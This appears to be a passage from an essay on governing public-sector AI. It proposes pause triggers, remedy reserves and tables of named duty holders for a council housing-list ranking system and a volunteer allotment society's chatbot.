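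Civic AI would require people to prove that they have standing before they can trigger a pause, without making their identity public. It would also limit the number of appeals from each community and give priority to people directly affected. The limit could do harm. In another part of the flood-bot story, speakers of one language send in many appeals because the bot has mistranslated the rules on proof. A cap would have blocked some of the appeals that exposed the fault. Fees would be worse for a family that has just lost its home, and Schmitz and colleagues find that such barriers, though quick to introduce, often make services less accessible.

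A better trigger for a pause would be the number of successful appeals. Each week the council could draw 30 appeals at random, have someone decide them quickly, and pause the system if unusually many succeed. Thousands of baseless appeals would then make a pause less likely, but they could also hide a real problem, so the council would need to sample each type of complaint separately.

The operator can cheat too. If refusals trigger a pause, a nervous manager can leave doubtful claims undecided to avoid one, so the 48-hour promise has to apply alongside the refusal count. A pause also harms people. The city can easily reverse an emergency payment on paper, but Elena may already have spent the money on food.

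### Paying for mistakes

Under the contract, the supplier sets aside money for remedies before launch. The supplier will presumably add this to its price, so the public still pays something, but the money is available when a family needs it.

If the council expects to find ten wrongly ranked families a year, each after five months, and pays them £200 for every month lost, it needs a reserve of £10,000, which a council can manage. A residents' association with an income of £4,000 a year would spend a quarter of it compensating one such family.

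Civic AI recognises that only wealthy organisations might be able to afford a reserve, and proposes shared insurance or an automatic pause for less harmful systems. It sets the level of protection by the harm a system can do, so volunteers get no exemption for being volunteers. This is fair to the people affected, but a small housing co-operative that used AI to decide who must leave could still need a reserve it cannot afford. It should then make those decisions without AI.

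### When someone overrules the owner

The participation officer in the flood-bot story has promised decisions within 48 hours. If she wants to change a rule to keep that promise and the board vetoes the change, claims will run late, the city will pay penalties, and her name will be on the weekly statement. She will have become a moral crumple zone, even though the contract was supposed to give her enough authority.

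Civic AI requires the board to publish its reasons, which helps because anyone can see that she was not free to act. But the contract should go further and transfer the promise along with the decision. If the board vetoes her change, it should answer for the delay until it lifts the veto. The same should apply when a chief executive cuts her staff.

The project protects the board's budget and terms of office so that nobody can capture the board. This also makes careless members harder to remove, so the board would itself need to answer to another body, perhaps at an annual hearing before the elected council.

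### A table of duties for the housing list

The table below is a suggestion for the invented council. It borrows ideas from Civic AI, but neither that project nor any other source divides the duties this way.

| Stage | Duty | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Run the system beside the manual ranking for a month and publish the differences | Housing director |
| Before purchase | Secure the supplier's reasons and its payment into a reserve by contract | Chief executive |
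| Before purchase | Hear applicants and publish advice, including on when to pause | Chair of the tenants' panel |
| Before purchase | Decide whether to buy, set the thresholds and reply to the advice | Cabinet member for housing |
| Daily use | Check suspicious files and a random sample, and hold back a doubtful list | Housing officer |
| Daily use | Provide the hours for those checks and a deputy | Housing director |
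| Daily use | Look for patterns across each month's lists | Data analyst |
| Daily use | Decide when a paused system may restart | Housing director |
| After an error | Explain it to the family | Housing director |
| After an error | Correct the ranking | Review officer who did not confirm the list |
| After an error | Pay compensation from the reserve | Finance officer |
| After an error | Establish the cause and report it to councillors | Internal auditor |
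| After an error | Judge how each holder behaved | Scrutiny committee |
| At renewal | Publish a signed account of errors and corrections | Chief executive |
| At renewal | Advise whether a machine should rank families at all | Chair of the tenants' panel |
| At renewal | Renew or end the contract, with reasons | Cabinet member for housing |
| At any time | Deal with whatever the table has missed | Chief executive |

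One cabinet member decides on the purchase, so that nobody can later claim to have been outvoted. The scrutiny committee is the only group with a duty, because disagreement helps when judging conduct. Its members should be councillors who took no part in the purchase.

The tenants' panel has no veto, but if it finds a serious fault between meetings, it can ask the housing officer to hold back the list. She must do so or give written reasons by Friday. The finance officer, who can already halt the council's spending, pays families without waiting for anyone to decide who was at fault. The contract lapses if the cabinet member does nothing when it comes up for renewal.

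In this version, the month-long trial might have included some photographed letters, in which case the director would have seen the system score them zero. If the trial missed them, the housing officer would probably find the family's file among those with a hospital letter and no medical points. If she missed it too, the family would have one person to telephone. Civic AI suggests answering urgent appeals within 48 hours, ordinary ones within seven days and complex ones within thirty. An appeal from a family with a sick child in a damp room should count as urgent.

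### A lighter version for volunteers

Most small groups have no analyst, auditor or legal department. Suppose a volunteer-run allotment society uses a chatbot to sort 50 emails from people who want a plot. The following division, also an original suggestion, needs only four people.

| Stage | Duty | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Ask members to vote on what the chatbot may do | Chair |
| In use | Compare its list with the original emails each month, and switch it off if a member objects in writing | Secretary |
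| After an error | Explain the mistake to the applicant | Chair |
| After an error | Correct the list and offer the applicant the next free plot | Plot steward |
| After an error | Hear the applicant's complaint if this does not settle it | Officer of a neighbouring society |
| Each year | Ask members to renew permission, which otherwise ends | Chair |

A spiteful member could object every month, but the society would lose little, because the secretary can sort 50 emails by hand in an evening. Offering the next free plot is a better remedy than money and requires no reserve. The neighbouring society's officer is important because everyone else on the committee will probably know one another. The society shouldn't use the chatbot to expel members, because a free plot cannot so easily repair the harm of expulsion.

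### Many duties, one holder each

One objection to the council's table is that dividing 17 duties among ten holders seems to recreate the problem of many hands. After the family's story appears in the newspaper, the director can blame the officer, the officer can blame the supplier, and the chief executive can point to the table and say that everyone had a role.

Under the table, each holder answers for whether they did a particular thing, not for the whole outcome. If the trial contained no photographed letters, the director failed to test properly. If the officer had the family's file in front of her and enough time to read it, she answers for leaving the zero in place. If she wrote in March that she lacked the time and the director did nothing, the director also answers for failing to act. The scrutiny committee can reach a separate finding on each point without deciding how much of the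 family's five months each person is responsible for.

This works less well where a problem falls between two duties. The analyst might notice that photographed letters score badly and tell the supplier, while the officer assumes that the supplier has fixed it. The last line of the table assigns such problems to the chief executive in advance, so he is responsible even for those he did not foresee.

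The family may suffer even when every holder does the job well. In that case nobody deserves blame, but the director still explains, the review officer moves the family up the list and the finance officer pays.

A division of duties can look complete on paper even when those who hold the duties have little power. Civic AI proposes counting how many promises have named owners and how many of those owners have matching authority. Names are easy to supply, but to measure authority, the internal auditor would have to ask each owner privately whether they could do their job that week.
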